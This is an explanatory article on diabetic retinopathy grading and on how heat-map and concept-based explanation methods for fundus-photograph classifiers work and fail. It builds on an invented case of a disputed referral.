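# Explaining a diabetic retinopathy classifier's prediction and judging whether the explanation is valid

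## The eye photograph, the classifier and a disputed referral

Diabetic retinopathy (DR) is damage that diabetes does to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In high-income countries it is the most common cause of new blindness among adults aged 20 to 74, according to the American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026). People can have sight-threatening disease without noticing symptoms, so health services screen people with diabetes, often with a colour photograph of the back of the eye, called a fundus photograph. Image classifiers, programs that turn such a photograph into a score for disease, now do part of the grading. The association lists three that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for DR screening.

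A classifier's prediction often comes with an explanation, most commonly a heat map, which is a coloured overlay showing how much each part of the photograph supposedly contributed to the prediction. A doctor may disagree with the heat map. Judging whether the explanation is valid then takes some knowledge of both the disease and how the classifier learned to recognise it.

### Lesions

The first visible sign of DR is usually the microaneurysm, a bulge in the wall of a capillary that looks like a small red dot. As the disease advances, vessels bleed into the retina and parts of the retina lose their blood supply. New vessels may grow in response, a stage called proliferative DR. At any stage, vessels can also leak fluid into the macula, the central region that serves sharp vision, causing swelling called macular oedema.

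The lesions, the visible signs of all this, are small. *Diabetic retinopathy classification for supervised machine learning algorithms* (Nakayama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the size rule from the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), a large trial whose grading system researchers still use. A microaneurysm is a red spot with clear margins, less than 125 microns (an eighth of a millimetre) at its longest. A larger red spot with irregular margins is a haemorrhage. Haemorrhages look like dots, blots or flames, depending partly on which layer of the retina holds the blood.

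The two kinds of pale lesion are hard and soft exudates. Hard exudates are yellow deposits of fat from leaking vessels. Soft exudates, or cotton-wool spots, mark places where the nerve-fibre layer has lost its blood supply. Cotton-wool spots have no standard size. *Multimodal imaging features of non-proliferative and proliferative diabetic retinopathy* reports them in photographs of 36 of 120 eyes with non-proliferative disease, as irregular yellowish-white patches with blurred edges. More advanced disease changes the vessels. Veins become uneven in width (venous beading), and dilated or newly formed capillaries, called intraretinal microvascular abnormalities (IRMA), appear within the retina.

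A red dot in an eye photograph may be a microaneurysm, a pigment spot or an artefact. *Grading definitions for referable disease*, the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme's rules for graders in England, tells them to distinguish microaneurysms from pigment spots by viewing the photograph both in colour and in a red-free version. To rule out artefacts, they should look for the same dot on an overlapping photograph if there is one.

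### Grades and the referral line

Few practising doctors used ETDRS grading, which has many levels and requires graders to compare each eye with standard photographs. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology, a workshop of 30 specialists agreed on a simpler scale in April 2002, the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale. Most public image datasets now use it. The table follows the definitions in Cleland (2023), *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, and adds the usual referral line.

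| Grade | Name | Defining signs | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No DR | None | No |
| 1 | Mild | Microaneurysms only | No |
| 2 | Moderate | More than microaneurysms (haemorrhages, hard exudates or cotton-wool spots) but less than grade 3 | Yes |
| 3 | Severe | More than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants, or definite venous beading in at least two, or prominent IRMA in at least one; no sign of grade 4 | Yes |
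| 4 | Proliferative | New vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel of the eye | Yes |

A single photograph does not fully show all four quadrants, so Araújo, Aresta and colleagues (2019) dropped the quadrants from their version of the scale in *DR|GRADUATE*. They note that specialists who grade one photograph estimate the state of the whole eye from experience.

Referable DR, meaning DR severe enough to send the patient to an eye specialist, usually starts at grade 2. The American Diabetes Association uses this threshold and also counts any macular oedema as referable. Oedema is hard to judge from a photograph because a flat image does not show the retina's thickness, so graders commonly use hard exudates near the centre of the macula as a proxy.

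The referral threshold is a convention, and England sets it differently. Under the *Features-based grading outcomes guidance*, an eye with a few microaneurysms and a cotton-wool spot has only background retinopathy and returns to routine screening. On the international scale, the same eye is grade 2. Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, turned both sets of rules into software and applied them to photographs with marked lesions. In one dataset, both rule sets gave definite decisions on 570 eyes, and their referral decisions were opposite for 153 of them (26.8%). That figure assumes that none of the retinas was thickened. When Rovai and Rovai treated thickening as unknown, the English rules gave no definite answer for any of the disputed eyes, so the conflict depends on thickening, which the camera cannot record.

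### Reference grades and the people who assign them

Training or testing a classifier requires a reference grade for each photograph, which is the grade the study treats as correct. Researchers can take the majority vote of several graders, or let a senior grader settle disagreements between two others. The method that takes the most work is adjudication, in which graders discuss each disputed photograph until they all agree.

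*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) examines how far these methods diverge. Three retina specialists each graded 1,813 usable photographs alone, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Measured against that consensus, each specialist working alone had missed between 18% and 26% of the photographs with moderate or worse DR. Specificity, the share of photographs below that level that they graded correctly, was above 99% for all three. A majority vote of their individual grades still missed 12% of the photographs with moderate or worse DR, including 22 that the vote graded as free of DR and the discussion moved to moderate.

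Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs and did about as well as the individual specialists. Their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) against the consensus was 0.80 to 0.84. QWK measures agreement on the five grades and counts large errors more than small ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Krause and colleagues also had a specialist go through the 193 photographs on which the ophthalmologists' majority vote differed from the consensus, and assign a reason to each:

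- In 69 the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm.
- In 39 the question was whether a mark was a lesion or an artefact, such as dust on the lens.
- In 30 they had taken a microaneurysm for a haemorrhage or the reverse.

In an eye with no other lesion, confusing a microaneurysm (grade 1) with a haemorrhage (grade 2) changes whether the patient is sent home or referred to a specialist.

Human graders are much more reliable on advanced disease. In a large London comparison covered by Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, first-line graders caught 96.4% of cases with active proliferative DR. Graders struggle mostly near the referral threshold, where the lesions are few and tiny. The three specialists also reported that adjudication was more precise than their everyday practice, so even a single expert's reading in a clinic is a weaker standard than an adjudicated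 grade.

### Training from one grade per photograph

Krause and colleagues' classifier is a convolutional neural network, a long chain of simple calculations on pixel values with millions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. It learned from about 1.66 million graded photographs of 238,610 people. In this kind of training, nobody marks the haemorrhages or microaneurysms in the photographs.

For a classifier with a single output for referable DR, a standard way to train works as follows. The network receives a photograph and returns a score p between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 if the reference grade is 2 or above and 0 otherwise. A formula, the cross-entropy loss, measures the error:

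loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the label is 1, a score of 0.81 gives a loss of 0.21 and a score of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30. Training then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

The graders' knowledge enters the formula only through the label y, and no term in the formula refers to a location in the photograph. A network can reduce its loss by responding to haemorrhages, because they correlate with a label of 1. It can do so just as well by responding to anything else that correlates with the label, whether or not an ophthalmologist would consider it a sign of disease.

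A photograph's label can fail to match what the photograph shows, even when the graders are careful. Much of the training set came from EyePACS, an American screening network whose graders look at three photographs of an eye and give the eye a single grade. Krause and colleagues copied that grade to all three photographs, so a photograph could have a grade of 2 because of a haemorrhage outside its frame.

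The network also learns the grading rules used to label its training photographs. Rovai and Rovai trained identical networks on the same 310 photographs, changing only the rules that produced the referral labels. The network trained on English labels matched the English rules on 92.3% of photographs and the international rules on 79.7%. A classifier can therefore be accurate by the labels it was trained on and still refer patients whom the local programme would not.

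Photographs usually have to be shrunk before they enter the network, which matters for small lesions. At 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of an earlier version of the classifier, a microaneurysm may cover one pixel or less. Krause and colleagues raised the size to 779 by 779, where a microaneurysm covers about 6.8 pixels. But accuracy hardly improved beyond roughly 450 by 450, where, scaling down from that figure, a microaneurysm covers little more than two pixels. They suggest that networks may need less resolution than people do to detect DR lesions, though their accuracy figures cannot show which pixels the network was using.

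### What the score means

A score leads to a referral when it exceeds a threshold that people have chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also sends more healthy people to the specialist. Screening programmes tend to accept that trade, and Krause and colleagues set their thresholds accordingly. Their classifier detected 204 of the 210 photographs with moderate or worse DR. It also graded 123 other photographs as moderate or worse, so more than a third of its 327 positive results were wrong by the adjudicated grades. Most of these false positives came from eyes with mild disease. Of the 125 photographs that the specialists had agreed were grade 1, the classifier placed 75 above the referral threshold.

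A score of 0.81 means an 81% chance of referable DR only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 81% of photographs with scores near 0.81 really are referable. Raw scores from neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Sulman, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *CalibCause*, sorted the predictions of five DR classifiers by confidence and compared the confidence in each group with the share of correct grades. All five were overconfident, with an average gap of 17 to 27 percentage points. A correction fitted on separate photographs cut the gap to between 2.5 and 3.6 points. These figures concern confidence in one of five grades, so they cannot be used to correct a referral score of 0.81, but they are reason enough not to assume that a raw score is a reliable probability.

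The thresholds between grades also transfer poorly to new datasets. When Sulman and colleagues left EyePACS out of the training data and then tested on it, their main model's QWK was 0.524, compared with 0.746 for a version also trained on EyePACS photographs. Resetting the thresholds with 200 labelled EyePACS photographs raised the main model's QWK to 0.597. Part of the loss therefore came from where the local graders drew the boundaries between grades, not from the network's ability to detect signs of disease.

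### An invented case

In this invented case, a patient with type 2 diabetes attends screening and has one photograph taken of each eye. For the left eye, the classifier returns a raw score of 0.81 for referable DR, which is above the clinic's threshold, so the software recommends a referral. The heat map for that eye is brightest on a patch beside the macula. It is also bright along the border of the image, where the retina meets the black surround.

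An ophthalmologist examines the photograph and sees at most one microaneurysm. That makes the eye grade 1, or grade 0 if the dot is something else. The ophthalmologist would not refer the patient, and the scale does not support a referral for a lone microaneurysm either. Rovai and Rovai point out that such an eye fits two rows of the international referral table, one calling for another examination in one to two years and the other in six to twelve months. The ophthalmologist cannot check whether the dot is an artefact by looking at an overlapping view, because there is only one photograph of the eye.

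Real heat maps can also show this odd-looking glow at the border. In Sulman and colleagues' paper, one heat map, for a part of the network meant to specialise in fine lesions, highlights the image border as well as the retina.

### Two meanings of "valid"

The ophthalmologist in the invented case might ask whether the heat map is a valid explanation, which could mean two things. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the classifier's output depended on, and *plausible* if it agrees with what a clinician would expect to see. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other.

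Suppose a hospital with many severely ill patients uses a camera that leaves a small notch at the edge of every photograph. A classifier trained on these photographs and on others from clinics with healthier patients could learn to raise its score whenever the notch is present. A heat map that highlights the notch would seem absurd to any ophthalmologist, but it would correctly show what the classifier relies on, so it would be faithful without being plausible. Dismissing the heat map as faulty would mean discarding the best available evidence that the classifier has a serious defect.

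Now suppose that a photograph contains an obvious haemorrhage and the heat map highlights it. The ophthalmologist agrees with the heat map. But when an engineer digitally replaces the haemorrhage with normal-looking retina, the score does not change. The output did not depend on the haemorrhage, so the heat map is plausible but not faithful. This combination is the more dangerous of the two in a clinic because nothing about it prompts anyone to check.

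Neither property makes the referral correct, since a perfectly faithful heat map can accompany a wrong prediction. And the patient may need a specialist even if the heat map is nonsense.

In the invented case, the ophthalmologist finds the heat map implausible because the border is not a place to look for DR and the patch beside the macula shows little or nothing that would justify a referral. That objection may be sound, but the heat map may still accurately show how the classifier reached its score of 0.81. Even an experienced ophthalmologist cannot settle this by looking harder at the photograph. Someone has to alter the photograph or the classifier and see how the score and the heat map change.

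## Making a heat map of the prediction

The classifier in the invented case returns only a score. A separate program, the attribution method, then calculates the heat map from the classifier and the photograph. One attribution method measures how the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, while another measures how far the score falls when a grey square covers part of the retina. Two heat maps of the same prediction can therefore look different without either being wrong.

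Every method needs a number to explain. Just before the end of its calculation, a referral classifier has a value called the logit, S, which can be any positive or negative number. The last step squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

Methods often start from the logit, which is 1.45 for a score of 0.81. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives a reason that applies to classifiers with several outputs: the probability of one class can rise merely because the values for the other classes fall. If the classifier has one output per DR grade, someone also has to choose which grade to explain, and the map for grade 2 may differ from the map for grade 4.

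### The plain gradient

For a pixel value x_i (one pixel in one colour channel), the gradient is the rate at which the logit changes as that value changes:

g_i = ∂S / ∂x_i

Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, the procedure used in training to work out how to adjust the parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed and the calculation continues back to the pixels. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel in the photograph. Each pixel has three gradient values, one per colour, so Simonyan and colleagues ignore the signs and keep the largest value.

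The gradient shows which pixels affect the score most when changed slightly. If the classifier were a weighted sum of pixel values, its weights would completely explain the score. A deep network is far more complicated, but for very small changes to one photograph it behaves approximately like a weighted sum whose weights are the gradient's values.

The gradient measures the effect of very small changes, so it may be a poor guide to how the score would change if a haemorrhage were removed. A steep gradient can also appear on healthy retina, where a slightly redder pixel would raise the score. Once the gradient's sign is discarded, the map does not show whether a pixel supports the prediction or counts against it, as Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024) note in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*.

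### Integrated Gradients

The gradient can also be zero at a feature that made all the difference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a step that most convolutional networks apply many times, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x between 0 and 1, where its slope is 1, and stays at 1 above that, where its slope is 0. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

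Something similar can happen in an eye with many haemorrhages. Once the classifier has more than enough evidence for a referral, slightly altering any one haemorrhage barely changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero.

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by starting from a baseline, an image x′ that stands for the absence of evidence. It blends the baseline into the photograph step by step, computes the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

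IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt

F is the output being explained, and t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the photograph). In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. Since x changes by 2, the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

The attributions always add up to the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. The method therefore divides the rise in the score, from the baseline to this photograph, among the pixels. If a black baseline scores 0.01 in the invented case, the attributions add up to 0.80. If it scores 0.30, they add up to only 0.51, and the map does not explain the other 0.30.

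In practice, developers approximate the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. If the slope at the bend is counted as 0, the example's total is 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100, instead of the exact value of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the exact value, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off.

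They also tried the method on a DR grading network, with a black baseline. In the photograph they show, the attributions fall on a few small areas that appear to be lesions. The attributions are positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside them. They take this to mean that the network responds to the boundary of a lesion. One photograph is weak evidence for that, but a doctor who doesn't know about this pattern could easily mistake a hollow lesion on a heat map for a fault.

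### Guided Backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity*. It is the gradient calculation with one extra rule at every ReLU. Call the unit's input on the way forward z, and the value arriving from the layer above on the way back g. The plain gradient passes g down if z is positive. Guided Backpropagation passes it down only if z and g are both positive:

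passed down = g × [z > 0] × [g > 0]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If z is 2 and g is −3, the plain gradient passes −3 to the layer below, while Guided Backpropagation passes 0. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the rule as a combination of two earlier ones. Plain backpropagation applies only the condition on z, and DeconvNet applies only the condition on g.

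The resulting map shows only which pixels connect to the output along at least one path on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) points out that such a map has many more zeros than a plain gradient map. It therefore looks clean, with crisp marks on an empty background.

Guided Backpropagation's maps look clean partly because the method discards all negative influence. It also separates classes badly. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the method's maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. A crisp outline around a haemorrhage may likewise reflect what the network detects in any retina, whether that detail raises or lowers the referral score. Like the plain gradient, the method is computed only at the photograph itself,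 so it gives 0 for f(x) at x = 2.

The rule assumes a network built from ReLUs, but some newer networks use other functions. Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology*, ran it on EfficientNet, which uses a smoother function called swish. The software produced maps without an error. The method had clearly outperformed the others on the older networks, but it did not clearly outperform them on EfficientNet.

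### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the logit as a quantity to share out. It divides the logit among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and continues down to the pixels. In the simplest version, unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) × R_j

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the layer above, and R_j is the share that unit j passes on. The sum over k covers all the units that feed unit j, and each receives a part of R_j in proportion to its contribution.

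LRP assigns each pixel a share of the logit according to a given rule. The choice of rule matters a good deal. A common family of rules, called alpha-beta, handles positive and negative contributions separately, multiplying the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1.

Suppose that a unit has a share of 2 to pass on and has received +3 from one unit and −1 from another. Three versions of LRP divide the share as follows:

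| Rule | To the +3 unit | To the −1 unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest version | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

All three account for the whole share, but they can produce very different pictures when repeated over dozens of layers. In *Systematic Comparison of Heatmapping Techniques in Deep Learning*, Van Craenendonck, Elen and colleagues (2020) tried 16 configurations of LRP on three DR networks. For each network they picked the configuration that best matched the lesions specialists had marked, and it was a different one each time. This is a sensible way to find plausible maps, but it doesn't show that the chosen configuration describes the network better than the other 15.

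Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection. LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give the same output for every possible image but compute it differently. Part of an LRP map may therefore reflect how the network computes its output. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients do not have this problem, because they depend only on how the output varies with the input.

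### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM does not go all the way back to the pixels. It stops at a late layer, where the network holds a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map responds to some learned pattern and records roughly where in the photograph the pattern occurs. Selvaraju and colleagues first give each feature map A^k a weight, the average gradient of the logit over the Z cells of the grid:

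v_k = (1/Z) × Σ_i Σ_j ∂S / ∂A^k_ij

They then add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero:

heat map = ReLU(Σ_k v_k A^k)

Grad-CAM highlights the regions where patterns that, on average, increase this output are active. Two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells can illustrate the effect of the last step. The first has a weight of 0.5 and the second has a weight of −0.2, so activity in the second counts against disease.

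| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three cells look equally blank on the finished heat map. In the top right cell, the network detected evidence against disease. In the bottom left, it detected some evidence for disease and some against it, and in the bottom right it detected none.

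Selvaraju and colleagues had good reason to remove the negative cells, because their everyday photographs could contain several objects and a negative cell probably belonged to some other object. When they kept the negative cells and used the maps to draw a box around the named object, the error rate rose from about 60% to 75%. In a referral classifier, which doesn't choose between objects, the negative cells are the ones that count against referral, and a doctor who disagrees with the referral might want to see them. Reversing the sign of the gradients brings them back. In the example, the reversed map has 1.0 in the top right cell and 0.5 in the bottom left. Software could show it beside the usual map.

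### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The heat map shows the drop in the score:

drop at (u, v) = p(photograph) − p(photograph with the square at (u, v))

Hiding part of the picture and measuring how much the score falls is the easiest method to explain to a doctor. In one published example, a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". Because the method uses only the inputs and outputs, a hospital could apply it to a commercial product without access to its network, if the product accepts altered photographs and reports a score.

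It is slow, however, because moving the square one pixel at a time over an image of 224 by 224 pixels means running the classifier about 50,000 times, while the plain gradient takes a single backward pass. The size of the square also matters. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on everyday photographs and preferred 35. On a 45-degree fundus photograph shrunk to 224 pixels, a 35-pixel square would hide a patch of retina about 2 mm wide, enough to cover the whole optic disc (the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye).

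Occlusion can also miss lesions that duplicate each other. If an eye has 30 haemorrhages and any ten are enough for a high score, hiding them one at a time changes almost nothing, and the map stays nearly blank. Occlusion can make the opposite error too, highlighting areas that didn't matter to the original prediction. The classifier has probably never seen a retina with a grey square on it, so the score may change because the picture is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues make this objection to altering pixels in general.

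### Lesion size and the grid

In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches before processing it. Their photographs were 224 pixels wide and the patches were 14 pixels wide, so the heat map had 16 by 16 cells.

In an average eye, one degree of the field of view corresponds to roughly 0.29 mm on the retina, so a 45-degree photograph covers about 13 mm of retina from side to side. If the retina fills the width of the image, each of the 16 cells across that width spans about 0.8 mm, or half the width of the optic disc. One pixel spans about 0.06 mm.

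Even the largest microaneurysm, at just under 0.125 mm, is therefore only about two pixels wide and fills about 2% of its cell. Many are smaller. Krause and colleagues' size estimate for a 299-pixel image is equivalent to roughly half a pixel in a 224-pixel image.

A bright cell cannot single out a microaneurysm, because the area it marks might also contain part of a vessel, a few exudates and a lot of normal retina. In a transformer, patches also exchange information, so the activity in one cell can depend partly on something in another.

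The software stretches the small grid over the photograph and smooths the steps between cells, which hides how coarse the grid is. The result is a soft glow whose curved edges come from the smoothing, so a doctor should not compare them with the outline of a lesion. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM failed to highlight some very thin bicycles in everyday photographs, and they suspected that the 14-by-14 grid was the cause.

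A larger input image makes the grid finer. Van Craenendonck and colleagues used images 448 pixels wide, which give a 28 by 28 grid in the last group of layers of VGG16, one of their networks. On a 45-degree photograph, each cell would span a little under 0.5 mm, still almost four times the width of the largest microaneurysm. The other gradient-based methods and LRP give a value for every pixel, so the size of the input image limits their resolution. At 512 pixels, the size Ayhan and colleagues used, the largest microaneurysm is about five pixels wide.

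### Choices that change the picture

Someone who has picked a method still has several settings to choose, all of which change the heat map but not the classifier or its score.

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so a pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero attribution. With a black baseline, the black surround of a fundus photograph gets zero however strongly the network responds to it. Dark haemorrhages are also weighted less than pale exudates because they differ less from black. A baseline in the average colour of the retina would treat the two more equally, but the surround could then appear in the heat map. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that contains no signal and that the network scores near zero. For a fundus classifier, someone has to check that the chosen baseline does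 score near zero.

Grad-CAM can make a heat map from any convolutional layer. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that they locate the object progressively worse because they respond to local detail such as edges. Van Craenendonck and colleagues tried every layer on 54 fundus photographs and kept the one whose heat maps best matched the marked lesions. In VGG16, this was the first layer of the last convolutional group, whereas the usual choice is the last layer of that group.

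**Signs and colour channels.** Methods that trace the prediction back to the pixels produce three values per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Depending on how these are combined, the same pixel can be the brightest on one map and invisible on another. If the values are 0.5, −0.6 and 0.1, Simonyan and colleagues' rule, which takes the largest value regardless of sign, gives 0.6. Van Craenendonck and colleagues took the largest value, 0.5. Ayhan and colleagues added the three together, which gives 0.

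Raw values have no natural scale, so software usually normalises them by dividing by the largest value in the map. Every map then has a spot at full brightness, even the map of a healthy eye with a score of 0.02. This means a doctor cannot compare brightness between two patients, or between the left and right eyes of one patient. Dividing by the maximum also lets a few extreme pixels dim everything else, and Ayhan and colleagues found that it left their maps extremely sparse. Verma and colleagues instead divided by the 99th percentile and set anything above 1 to 1. On a 224 × 224 pixel image, about 500 pixels then appear at full brightness.

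Many programs hide values below a display threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum to draw boxes around objects. Verma and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 on their normalised scale when they compared maps with lesions. A low threshold gives broad highlighted areas that are likely to touch a lesion somewhere, but raising it shrinks those areas, and they may then miss most of the lesions.

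Heat maps have no standard colour scale. Ayhan and colleagues showed evidence for disease in red and evidence against it in blue. Sundararajan and colleagues used green for positive and red for negative in their DR example, so red has opposite meanings in the two papers. Selvaraju and colleagues used red for evidence in the Grad-CAM panels of one figure and blue for evidence in the occlusion panels of the same figure. They explain this in the caption, but a heat map in a clinic may not have a caption.

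### Small scattered lesions and large ones

A method that gives a value for every pixel, used on the largest input image the classifier accepts, is better for microaneurysms and other small scattered lesions. Van Craenendonck and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation heat maps matched microaneurysms best, while Grad-CAM heat maps matched haemorrhages and hard exudates best.

Doctors can easily overlook a few bright pixels on an image of a whole retina, however precisely they mark a lesion, so Ayhan and colleagues developed a way to enlarge the highlighted areas. They showed every value above a threshold at full brightness and chose the threshold so that a set share of the image lit up. They tuned this setting on lesions of all sizes, and the marks on microaneurysms and hard exudates then extended well beyond the lesions. They also suggest using coarse maps such as Grad-CAM to keep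 doctors from missing small lesions.

These recommendations are compatible if the doctor uses a coarse map to decide where to zoom in and a pixel-level map to see which dot within that area has the high value. Selvaraju and colleagues combine the two by multiplying Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation pixel by pixel. However, a lesion disappears from the combined map wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero, so it is safer to keep the separate maps available.

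Grad-CAM works well for large haemorrhages and dense groups of exudates because they can fill one or more cells of its grid. Pixel-level maps tend to cover only part of them. In Ayhan and colleagues' maps, some very large haemorrhages had almost no highlighting, even though the networks had classified the photographs correctly. Occlusion also works best when one large lesion accounts for most of the score, because a single square can then hide it.

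### The patch and the border glow

The software in the invented case does not indicate which method it uses. If it uses Grad-CAM on a 16-by-16 grid, the bright patch beside the macula may be a single cell 0.8 mm wide. The possible microaneurysm might lie inside that cell, but the map cannot show whether the dot or something else in the cell raised the score.

The glow along the border may be partly a matter of display. Suppose that a method which keeps the signs gave these raw values (also invented), and that the software then divided them by the largest:

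| Place | Raw value | Negatives removed | Signs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch beside the macula | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Border | −1.4 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Possible microaneurysm | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Removing the negative values leaves no glow at the border. Using absolute values makes the border the second brightest place on the map, even though it counted against referral. The dot is visible with a cut-off at 15% of the maximum but disappears at 50%.

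The grid could also cause the glow on the black surround. A cell at the border covers some retina and some surround, and smoothing would spread the brightness from a lesion near the edge across both. Or the software may use Integrated Gradients with a baseline that is not black. Switching to a black baseline would then remove any glow on the surround, but it wouldn't show that the network ignores the surround, because the formula gives black pixels a score of zero however the network uses them.

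Another possible source is the preparation of the photograph. Van Craenendonck and colleagues subtracted the local average colour from each image, a common way to even out the lighting, and then trimmed the image to 90% of its size to remove boundary effects. Near the edge of the retina, the local average includes some of the black surround, so the subtraction can leave a bright rim. Without trimming, the classifier's input would include this rim, which is absent from the photograph the ophthalmologist sees.

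An engineer can check most of this in an afternoon by printing the signed values, viewing the grid before smoothing, trying a second baseline and opening the prepared image. If the border still has a large positive value after these checks, the display probably isn't the cause, and the classifier may be using something at the edge of the photograph.

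## Explaining the prediction by clinical signs, altered images or built-in evidence

A heat map shows which part of the photograph affected the score, but not which feature in that part was responsible. In the invented case, the classifier may have responded to the possible microaneurysm in the bright patch beside the macula, to the edge of a vessel or to a speck of dust on the lens. Ophthalmologists look for lesions, so they could check an explanation more easily if it were given in terms of lesions.

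Researchers have tried several other ways to explain a DR classifier's prediction. They can measure how the classifier responds to a named sign such as a haemorrhage, alter the photograph until the prediction changes, or have a language model write a justification. They can also build a classifier that computes the grade from small pieces of the retina, so that nobody has to reconstruct the evidence afterwards.

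### Testing the response to a named sign

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test for haemorrhages, someone collects a set of photographs with haemorrhages and a set without. A program runs both sets through the classifier up to a chosen layer, which represents each photograph as a list of numbers called activations. The program then fits a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the photographs with haemorrhages.

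For a photograph x, the program then computes a directional derivative:

S_k(x) = ∇h_k(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the vector of activations, and h_k is the rest of the network, which turns them into the logit for grade k. S_k(x) is the rate at which that logit rises as the activations move in the haemorrhage direction. Suppose there are only two activations, the gradient is (0.6, −0.2) and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6). Then S = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, so a small step towards "haemorrhage" raises the logit.

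The TCAV score counts how often this happens across a whole grade:

TCAV score = (photographs of grade k with S_k > 0) / (all photographs of grade k)

If the derivative is positive for 41 of 50 photographs, the score is 0.82. The size of the derivative doesn't affect the score, so a photograph in which the clinical sign barely affects the logit counts as much as one in which the clinical sign largely determines it.

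Even two random sets of photographs yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different comparison images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. On everyday photographs, they used this test to reject a result that had made dots look important for recognising zebras.

They also tested TCAV on networks where they could check which cue each one relied on. They trained the networks on pictures with printed captions, then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on the picture or the text. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who looked at heat maps of the same networks, some made with Integrated Gradients, picked the more important cue 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

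The DR test used a five-grade classifier from Krause and colleagues' work. For grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with proliferative disease scored high and an irrelevant sign scored low. For grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should, but so did a sign labelled HMA (an abbreviation that usually covers haemorrhages and microaneurysms together), which is more typical of grade 2. The classifier also often misclassified grade 1 eyes as grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted the classifier to give HMA less weight in grade 1.

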